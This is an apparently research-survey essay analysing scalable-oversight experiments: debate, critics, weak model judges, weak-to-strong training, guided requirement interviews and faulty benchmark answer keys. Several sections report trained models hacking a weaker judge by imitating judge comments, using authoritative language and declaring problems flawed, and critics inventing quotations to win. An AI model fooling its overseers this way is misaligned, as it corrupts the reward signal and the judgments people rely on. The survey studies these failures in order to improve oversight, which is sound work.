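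The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The researchers report *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never finds a mistake.

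| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer alone (%) | Solved by judge alone (%) | Gain from adding a critic (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |
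| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions, while its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed.

The researchers explain the split by two conditions. The critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of those it reached without a critic and 16 to 31% of those it reached with one.

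A model's criticism may not help even if the model is better at checking solutions than at producing them. The stronger model was better at checking than producing in all five pairings, but its criticism didn't help in two of them.

The two conditions are plausible, but the researchers derived them from the same five pairings the conditions are meant to explain. Both conditions held in the three most capable pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data are not enough to tell which condition matters, or whether greater capability in general explains the different results.

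The successful results also raise the problem of deference again. In all three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer who skipped the judge and accepted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The judge's checking might be more useful against a deliberately misleading critic, but this critic was free to give its own verdict.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. One independent critique was enough for labelling solutions, and it cost less than a debate.

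### Advisers who try to reach agreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that advisers work together instead of trying to win. Two advisers start with different answers. In each turn, they look for the point their disagreement depends on, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

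The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from three difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with the new method and 49.2% with debate. The new method did better in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, advisers and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those 10.

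The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which exactly one adviser had started with the right answer, so these percentages do not measure accuracy on the benchmarks. Concentrating on disagreements makes sense because that is where a judge has a decision to make, but the filter changes the meaning of the scores in several ways.

Alone, the judges got only 19.6% of these questions right. The advisers gave them a much better starting point by narrowing the choice to two answers, one of which was always right. Choosing between the two at random would have scored 50%, slightly more than the judges scored with debate.

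Keeping only the questions on which exactly one adviser is right also makes differences between methods look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both advisers are right on 50, both are wrong on 20 and exactly one is right on 30. If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on, the new method gets about 69 of the 100 right and debate gets about 65. The new method's lead is 12.9 points on the filtered questions but only about four points overall.

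The experiment leaves out the 20 questions that both advisers get wrong. On some of these, the advisers would make the same mistake, and neither would point it out to the judge. A developer could set aside the questions on which two models agree, but would need the answer key to remove those on which they disagree and are both wrong.

Finally, the filter makes it easy to work out what deference would have achieved. The stronger adviser in each pair, Claude or Kimi, was right on 64.6% of the filtered questions on average. Always following it would have beaten the new method by 2.5 points and debate by more than 15:

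| Method | Claude and GPT-4o (%) | Kimi and GLM (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the stronger adviser | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Judge after the advisers seek agreement | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Judge after two separate one-sided arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |

Kimi and GLM were the only pair that did better by talking than the stronger model would have done alone. When Claude and GPT-4o discussed Humanity's Last Exam, the judges' final accuracy was about 38%, although Claude had started with the right answer on 63.6% of those questions. The two models had often ended up agreeing on the wrong answer.

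The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little effect on the results, since it accepted the answer on which the advisers agreed in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues present the method as especially useful for weak judges, which is true in that the judge has to do almost nothing. The experiment measures how often two honest models can persuade each other of the right answer, and the researchers state that they assume the advisers are honest. With no conflict of aims, it was reasonable for the judge to defer, but we therefore learn little about oversight from the experiment.

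### People and models judging the same debates

Most of these studies had no human judges, so they cannot show how well a model's decisions predict people's. Carro and colleagues used both human and model judges. The people read a set of debates and one-sided advice by Claude Opus 4.5, and eight models made more than 75,000 decisions about material from the same set.

In the first version of the test, the models simply answered, read the debate and answered again. In the second, the researchers instructed each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, to imitate people who start out with opinions. The results for the five larger models were:

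| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Before, with assigned beliefs (%) | After, with assigned beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 (p = .044) | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 (p = .16) | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 (p < .001) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 53.8 | 60.9 (p = .022) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 (p = .068) | 52.3 | 50.8 |

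Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, but this could be due to chance. Three small open models also did worse after the debates, but the drop was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below what guessing would give.

By comparison, people had gained about ten points, starting from 48.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but may not help weaker models. The results are poorly suited to that comparison because the larger models answered at least 85% of questions correctly before reading anything.

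### How much the starting accuracy explains

A judge that is already right most of the time has few wrong answers to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The same is true of an overseer checking a mostly accurate model. Among the people who read a debate, about 35% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and about 16% of those who started with the right answer switched away from it. The result was a gain of ten points because the two groups were about the same size.

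Now suppose a judge that starts at 85.3%, like Claude Sonnet 4, and changes its mind at exactly the same rates. It corrects 35% of its wrong answers and loses 16% of its right ones:

(0.35 × 14.7) − (0.16 × 85.3) = −8.5 points

It would finish at about 77%, slightly below the 79.0% that Claude Sonnet 4 actually scored. The same readiness to change answers can therefore look like successful correction in people and like harm in a model. The paper does not include this calculation, which is somewhat unfair to people because many of their right answers were guesses, and guesses are easier to give up than knowledge. But it shows that a gain for people and a loss for a model don't prove that the people judged the debate better.

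Starting accuracy is only part of the explanation. At the human rates, Gemma-3-4B would have lost only about two points, but it lost 25. It may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, as Carro and colleagues suggest.

The runs with assigned beliefs are a more direct test, because the models then started near 50%, as people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points and GPT-4o seven, which is similar to the human result. The other three still barely changed. High starting accuracy therefore seems to explain the lack of improvement in some models but not in others.

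Even this comparison is imperfect, because an average near 50% combines two extremes. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4 started at 91.4% and rose to 93.4%. With a false belief, it started at 13.1% and fell to 8.1%, whereas people with a false general belief had improved by about 24 points in the main experiment. The model seems less open to correction than people, but its failure to improve may show only which instruction it followed. It had been told both to answer from a certain point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave it good reason.

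Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, whereas most people had not come across them, and Khan's model judges had no access to the hidden story. This would explain the pattern better than the idea that models are generally unable to judge debates. It also fits the finding that a critic needs more knowledge than the judge. However, Carro and colleagues chose their models by overall benchmark performance, which does not show whether Opus 4.5 was better than each judge at telling these particular statements apart.

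### What a trial with models can predict

Khan's study offers a kinder test of models as substitutes, because neither people nor models could read the story:

| What the judge had | Model judges (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

With both model and human judges, the three conditions ranked in the same order, debate produced a 28-point gain, and letting the judge comment between rounds made little difference. But a trial with models alone would have badly underestimated how well people do with a single adviser. Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with model judges and only 10 with people.

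Some of the difference may come from who the people were and which questions they judged. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people, kept the 21 who did best on agreement with others and quality of explanation, and tested them on a smaller set of questions than the models. Still, anyone deciding whether debate justifies adding a second adviser needs to know how much better it works than using one, and the results from the models were misleading on that point.

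Models are more useful for testing whether a procedure works at all. Experiments with them can reveal unclear instructions, questions that judges can answer without help, or a method that does no better than deference. They can also suggest what to look for in people. For example, the gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critic, and people who received written critiques in Saunders's 2022 experiment seemed to find fewer flaws on their own. An experiment could directly measure whether a critic makes people check less.

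A method that fails with models may still work with people if the model already knew the answers or could not follow the arguments. Success with models is also not enough to recommend a method for people, who get tired, run out of time and bring their own beliefs to the task. Giving a model a human persona does not reliably remove these differences. According to Carro and colleagues, the models that Rahman and colleagues had given human personas judged COVID-19 claims more accurately than the people did.

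The large number of trials can also make the results look more certain than they are. Carro's 75,000 decisions came from eight models and 100 pairs of statements, and copies of one model tend to share its mistakes. Groups of three people had gained 19 points by voting, but three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs gained only about three, which could be due to chance. Using seven copies brought no significant improvement.

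Discussion among judges had no effect on accuracy when the judges were people, but it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied models. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven identical models. The models in the varied panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

These doubts about imitating people don't apply when the overseer will be a model. Developers already use models to rate other models' answers during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate for that purpose, with a weaker Gemini model judging a stronger one on mathematics problems. The weaker model was doing the job itself, so its verdicts were direct evidence of how well it could judge.

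## Training the model on what non-experts approve

In almost all of the experiments so far, the model stayed fixed while people or weaker models judged its answers. Cotra proposed having non-experts train a model on an open-ended task until it matched one that experts had trained. This is a harder test of oversight because the model adapts during training to whatever its judges reward.

### What happens to the errors that judges miss

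Suppose a judge approves 90% of a model's correct answers, 20% of its plainly wrong answers, and 95% of its wrong but convincing answers. Before training, 70 of every 100 answers are correct, 29 are plainly wrong, and one is wrong but convincing. The judge gives the right verdict on 86 of the 100, which looks like decent oversight.

Training then makes highly rated answers more common, and the convincing wrong answers are rated highest. If training were taken to the extreme, approval would rise from 70% to 95% while accuracy fell to zero. A test on fixed answers would barely have revealed this problem, because the judge's worst weakness affected only one answer in a hundred.

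Training a model on non-experts' approval can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model earns more reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on the approval of people with limited time raised approval without raising correctness. Signs of the problem had already appeared in the 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts. Cotra recounts that when the researchers optimised too hard for predicted human approval, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive. They dealt with this by penalising the model for straying too far from summaries that people had written.

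Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

### Specifying software through small choices

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, published in February 2026, comes closer to Cotra's kind of task than most sandwiching experiments. The task is to get a model to write a product requirements document, a professional plan that describes what a website should do and contains no code.

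The user starts with a vague request, such as to build a recipe-sharing platform. An interviewing agent, itself a language model, divides the plan into five parts: an overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as performance and security, business rules, and user experience. It then splits these into smaller topics and asks about each in turn. The user mostly picks or ranks options, but can also say they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the agent summarises the user's preferences and revises the remaining topics to fit them. When it has covered every topic, a model writes the document.

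One test request was for a tool that monitors how fast a website loads. The agent asked whether to judge "slow" by the time until the main content appears or until the server first responds, and whether alerts should be quiet, balanced or sensitive. A non-expert could hardly have written those requirements unprompted, but can choose between them once the agent has spelled them out.

People played only a small part in the experiment:

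- **The non-expert** was usually DeepSeek-R1, a language model instructed to act like one, in 37 test cases. The researchers also hired one real non-expert, who worked through 10 cases.
- **The overseen model**, which wrote the documents, was GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **The expert** was another language model, Qwen3-235B, which checked each document against a list of requirements. Human annotators reviewed the lists and called only 0.5% of the items unreasonable.

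The lists came from real websites. For each case, the researchers collected a site's features and had a model turn them into a requirements document, which they treated as what the user truly wanted. A new document's score is the share of those requirements it meets.

The researchers compared guided choices with two baselines. In one, a coding tool (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) wrote the document directly from the first request. In the other, the user and the model discussed the project in free chat.

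| Model writing the document | No interaction (%) | Free chat (%) | Guided choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

Guided choices did best with all three models. The researchers' headline figure of a 54% improvement is the relative gain over free chat with Gemini, the weakest baseline. The same result is a 19% improvement over no interaction, and with Claude the improvement is under 4%.

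Even the larger gains may be overstated. With GPT-5, the overall score rose by 16.7 percentage points over free chat, but none of its five parts rose by more than 12.8 points, which is hard to explain if the overall score is a fixed weighted average of the parts. A simple average still shows relative gains, but they are 18% for GPT-5 and 31% for Gemini instead of the reported 33% and 54%.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. According to a model judge, the sites met 65.6% of the requirements with guided choices and 33.8% without any interaction. Human judges, who scored the sites that could be put online, also rated the guided ones higher.

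### What the simulated user already knew

The simulated user had the full target document when it answered, so it could recognise the right option whenever the agent offered it. Real people often discover what they want only as they go along. The simulation did resemble human behaviour on single questions. In a check on 272 unfinished dialogues, human annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the answers, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them on 68%. But those annotators also had the target document, so the check does not cover users who are unsure what they want.

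The hired participant also worked from given requirements. Scores rose as this person answered more questions, which fits the simulated results, but one person is weak evidence. In the session about website speed, the participant seems to have accepted the recommended option on two of three consecutive questions. That may be sensible for a non-expert, but it is also deference to the model, and the study does not separate the users' contributions from the effect of the agent's recommendations.

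The finished document in that case left out access for other programs and a command-line tool, both of which the target had. A non-expert might never have asked for either. But the score depends on similarity to one existing website, so a different plan that served the user just as well would lose marks.

The experiment shows that a structured interview gets more of a user's requirements into a document than free chat does. The researchers also conclude that non-experts can produce expert-level documents this way, but they had no documents that experts wrote or supervised under the same conditions, so they couldn't measure how much of the gap to experts the method closed.

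### Training the interviewer on users' reactions

The same study then used the non-experts' reactions to train the interviewing agent, a smaller model (Qwen3-30B-A3B). After initial training on 700 examples, the agent went through reinforcement learning with a penalty equal to the share of its questions that the user answered "don't care". This signal requires no expertise and is available during the conversation.

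In a second version, the agent also earned rewards when its questions and the final document came closer to the target. The researchers call this an expert reward, but a model calculated it by comparing the text with the target document. The users were again simulated. All training covered only the first two parts of the document.

| Training of the interviewer | Score with Gemini writing (%) | Score with GPT-5 writing (%) |
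|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 53.2 | 61.6 |
| Plus users' reactions | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| Plus users' reactions and expert reward | 55.9 | 65.9 |

With GPT-5, users' reactions alone produced a gain of 1.3 points, about 30% of the 4.3 points that the combined reward produced. This is the closest the study comes to comparing non-expert training with expert training. With Gemini, the gain from users' reactions was only 0.4 points, or 0.9 if measured from a slightly different starting score that the researchers also report.

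The researchers see this as evidence that feedback from non-experts is enough to improve a stronger system, but improvements this small need to be replicated before they count as strong evidence. Results were also mixed on the parts that training didn't cover. With Gemini, users' reactions alone lowered the score by about two points on non-functional requirements and three on business rules, but with GPT-5 neither score fell.

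The reward also avoids much of the danger of training on approval. Users reacted to questions and never rated the finished document, so the agent had no incentive to make a bad document look good. It could still learn to skip a topic that users find dull but an expert would insist on, such as backups. Reward and document quality rose together during training, so this caused no visible problem overall.

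### Learning from a weaker teacher

An older line of research asks whether a model can learn more from flawed labels than the labels contain. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model as the teacher and a strong one as the student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, which later studies adopted, in three steps:

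1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. The result is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. This gives the strong ceiling.

The score, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), has the same form as gap recovered, with the teacher in place of the unassisted non-experts and the strong ceiling in place of the experts:

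PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Say the teacher labels 60% of questions correctly, the student reaches 75%, and the same large model reaches 90% when it trains on correct answers. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. If the student had copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, it would have scored 60% and the PGR would be zero.

A student can do better than its teacher because it may already have most of the relevant knowledge, possibly from expert answers in its original training text, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. Errors that follow no pattern are hard to imitate, so the student may ignore them. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the student can learn them as if they were part of the task.

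Burns and colleagues therefore added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. They report that GPT-4, trained this way by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Without such methods, the student stayed far below its full ability. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that RLHF may work poorly on superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

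Debate, critiques and guided choices are all meant to improve the supervisor's judgments, which in the example would mean raising the teacher's 60%. Weak-to-strong training leaves the labels as they are and relies on the student not to reproduce their errors. But when student and teacher disagree, nobody on the supervising side can tell which is right.

The teacher in these experiments also labels its examples once, before the student trains on them, so the student can't try different answers and find the ones the teacher will wrongly approve. High PGR therefore does not show that a weak judge could withstand reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and finds the ones the judge wrongly approves.

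A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the limits of the approach come mainly from the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher must perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, and the student must stop training before it starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer could measure that disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but would still have to trust the assumptions.

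The two approaches can also be combined. Kenton and colleagues report that Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate between strong models to produce training data for the weak teacher, so that the student could learn from better labels and still go beyond them.

### Training models to win debates

Unlike most debate experiments, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters. It assigned each debater one of two answers to a QuALITY question. After training, a model judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained a single adviser to persuade the judge.

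That experiment needed no correct answers for training, which is essential for a method meant to work on questions nobody can answer. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could show only that better debaters helped the judge, not whether debate teaches a model to give correct answers of its own.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters.) They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

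In the baseline, a solver writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first reads the solution and argues against it, and the judge sees both. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. One model learns both roles, but developers would use only the solver's first answer in deployment.

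The baseline model soon learned to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

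With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, reached a slightly higher peak and then stayed near it. The judge also remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A further run used the correct answers as the reward, to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect supervision:

| Training | Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | Weaker judge | 72.6 |
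| Solver and critic | Weaker judge | 74.7 |
| Solver only | Correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63), or 45%, of the remaining gap. This figure is measured from the baseline's peak, while Burns and colleagues would measure from the supervisor's own performance. The judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself. Measured from there, the baseline recovered 56% of the gap at its peak, and debate recovered 76%.

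The peak comparison is also too favorable to the baseline, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider debate's stability more important than the extra two points.

Slower training may also explain some of that stability. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so a baseline trained at the same slow rate would be a useful comparison. The difference in peaks is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs with varying instructions, and one run with correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

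### Why simpler fixes failed

Human raters in RLHF often compare two answers instead of scoring one. Kenton and colleagues tried this with the model judge, hoping that a correct solution would make the faults in a wrong one easier to see. The solver hacked the judge even faster, because the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. Requiring the solver to write its work in short, numbered steps also did worse than the baseline.

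Reward hacking may spread easily because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas each mathematics problem requires its own reasoning. When the researchers trained the model on correct answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When they trained it on the judge's verdicts, the difference was much smaller. They infer from this that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics. If so, training on a few questions where judges are easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

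The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline model quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level debate had reached with the normal judge. This reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

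### What the critic learned

The critics did not become honest reviewers, even though some of their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. They were rewarded only for rejections, and by late in training they rarely conceded that a solution was correct. They pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. They invented quotations from the solution when arguing before the weakened judge.

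Limits of 50 to 150 words on the critique kept judge hacking under control. Kenton and colleagues report that in early trials without a limit, the critic hacked the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. But a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

The researchers compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, since only the solver's answer has to be right. Some evidence suggests that training can still work with a misleading critic. When the researchers told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

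A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) found something similar. According to Kenton and colleagues, it also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, but used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. The solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A model's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, right answers still get three times as much reward on average. The judge would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer was correct, yet training would still favor correct answers. A method can therefore fail as a way of checking answers and still be useful for training, or the other way round.

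It is less clear how much the critic needs to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the solver and critic must learn together. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the most successful ones. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

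A further experiment suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. When the researchers trained a critic directly on whether its verdicts were correct, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's decisions may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

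None of these debate experiments trained a model on human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues expect current models to judge the next generation during training, because people cannot read millions of words of an AI agent's work quickly enough. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The researchers also suspect that any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, has flaws that a model will find with enough training. This would be as true of a panel of people as of a model acting as judge.

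Competition mathematics is also far from the open-ended tasks Cotra had in mind. Kenton and colleagues suggest studying debate training on such tasks by using smaller models as the debaters and judge, and a more powerful model, kept out of the training, to assess the results. This would be a sandwiching experiment with models in all three roles.

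## How far the expert ground truth can be trusted

Nearly every score in the experiments so far depends on an answer key. That key may contain mistakes, including errors by the experts behind it, or the experts may disagree so much that no single answer should count as correct. Where nobody has tested experts on a task, the expert accuracy used to calculate the gap recovered is a guess.

### Mistakes in the key

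When Bowman and colleagues tested MMLU questions on people, they found recurring formatting errors. The benchmark's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones, and the 2022 experiment used the corrected version.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, later had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The experts checked in turn whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key gave that option. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. Adjusting for subject size, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

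The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and about 30 of these had the wrong answer in the key. In both logical fallacies and college chemistry, more than 20% of questions were faulty. Many faults came from careless copying. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, so part of the question became option A and option D was lost. In formal logic, one question had two equivalent formulas among its options, differing only in their brackets, but the key listed only one as correct.

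These faults can make a model seem to know much less than it does. On virology, ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the original questions and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Only 43 sound questions were left, and the models in first and fifth place were one question apart. The change in ranking that Gema and colleagues also stress, with one Llama model rising from 16th place to first, is therefore less impressive than it sounds. In another subject, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Removing a few bad questions can't cause a drop that large, so something probably went wrong with the scoring.

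Answer keys can also be unreliable when specialists write every question. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

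The corrected version of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 came out on 12 June 2026 and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which left 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar.

The set had grown since 2024, so the 5% and the 42% do not describe exactly the same problems. Still, the early reviews evidently missed many mistakes. None of the experiments described so far used FrontierMath as a sandwiching task, but we would expect an expert's key to be unusually reliable in mathematics.

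### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose the key is wrong on a random share *e* of two-option questions, and an overseer's true accuracy is *a*. The overseer gets a mark for being right where the key is right, but also for being wrong where the key is wrong:

measured accuracy = *a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e*

If the experts' error rate *e* is 0.1, an overseer who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 74%. The ten-point difference shrinks to eight because the experts' errors multiply every difference by 1 − 2*e*. A perfect overseer scores only 90%, so the experts' errors look like failures of oversight.

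Smaller differences are also harder to detect. In this example, an experiment would need about twice as many independent answers to detect the difference with the same reliability. This could partly explain some of the null results in earlier sections, although nobody has shown that it does.

Errors in the key distort gap recovered less than gain over deference. If non-experts are right 50% of the time alone and 80% with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the true gap recovered is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 75%. Scoring against the faulty key lowers the 80% to 74% and the 90% to 82%, but the gap recovered is still (74 − 50) / (82 − 50), or 75%, because the errors shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The ratio stays the same only if the researchers score everyone, experts included, against the same key.

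With four options, a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong key by luck, and measured differences in accuracy are multiplied by 1 − 4*e*/3, where *e* is the share of keys that are wrong. If all of the estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions with faults behaved as if they had random wrong keys, this factor would be 0.91. The 2022 participants' 9.8-point gain over deference on MMLU would then be about 10.7 points with an error-free key. So random errors at this rate would hardly change how we read that experiment.

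### When overseers make the same mistakes as the experts

Real errors are often not random. People and models learn from the same textbooks and websites as the experts, and may pick up the same false beliefs. What matters then is how an overseer does on the faulty questions in particular:

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy on sound questions + *e* × share of faulty questions answered wrongly

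Consider two groups of overseers who answer 100 two-option questions, ten of which have a wrong key:

| | Group that checks carefully | Group that shares the experts' false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right on the 90 sound questions | 82 | 82 |
| Truly right on the 10 faulty questions | 8 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| Measured accuracy | 84% | 92% |

The careful group appears eight points worse when it is eight points better, and adding participants would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

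Some mistakes repeat across many answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes keys that treat depreciation or percentage growth at a constant rate as linear. Graders using these keys would reject correctly compounded answers and accept ones that make the same mistake.

A model may also have learned a faulty answer key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. They suggest that the models may have memorised the answers from their training text. In an oversight experiment, such memorisation would raise the score for accepting whatever the model says. People who rightly corrected the memorised mistakes would lose marks, which would reduce their measured gain over deference.

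*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used answers from 114 models to find questions that may be mislabelled, by looking for those where more capable models were less likely to give the answer in the key. Six of the models were reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One of these agreed with the apparently wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. It may have been trained on overlapping data or tuned too closely to the benchmark, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

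A second benchmark is not always an independent check either. Land and Bikel found that some errors in newer datasets came from labels copied from older ones.

### How often experts agree on GPQA

Rein and colleagues (2023) built GPQA with oversight research in mind and tested experts and non-experts on the same questions. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question. A second specialist in the field tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer could then revise it. A third specialist tried the revised version, and three skilled non-experts attempted the question with web access.

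*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives results for the main set of 448 questions, each with four options. Experts got 65% right. Non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question but got 34% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

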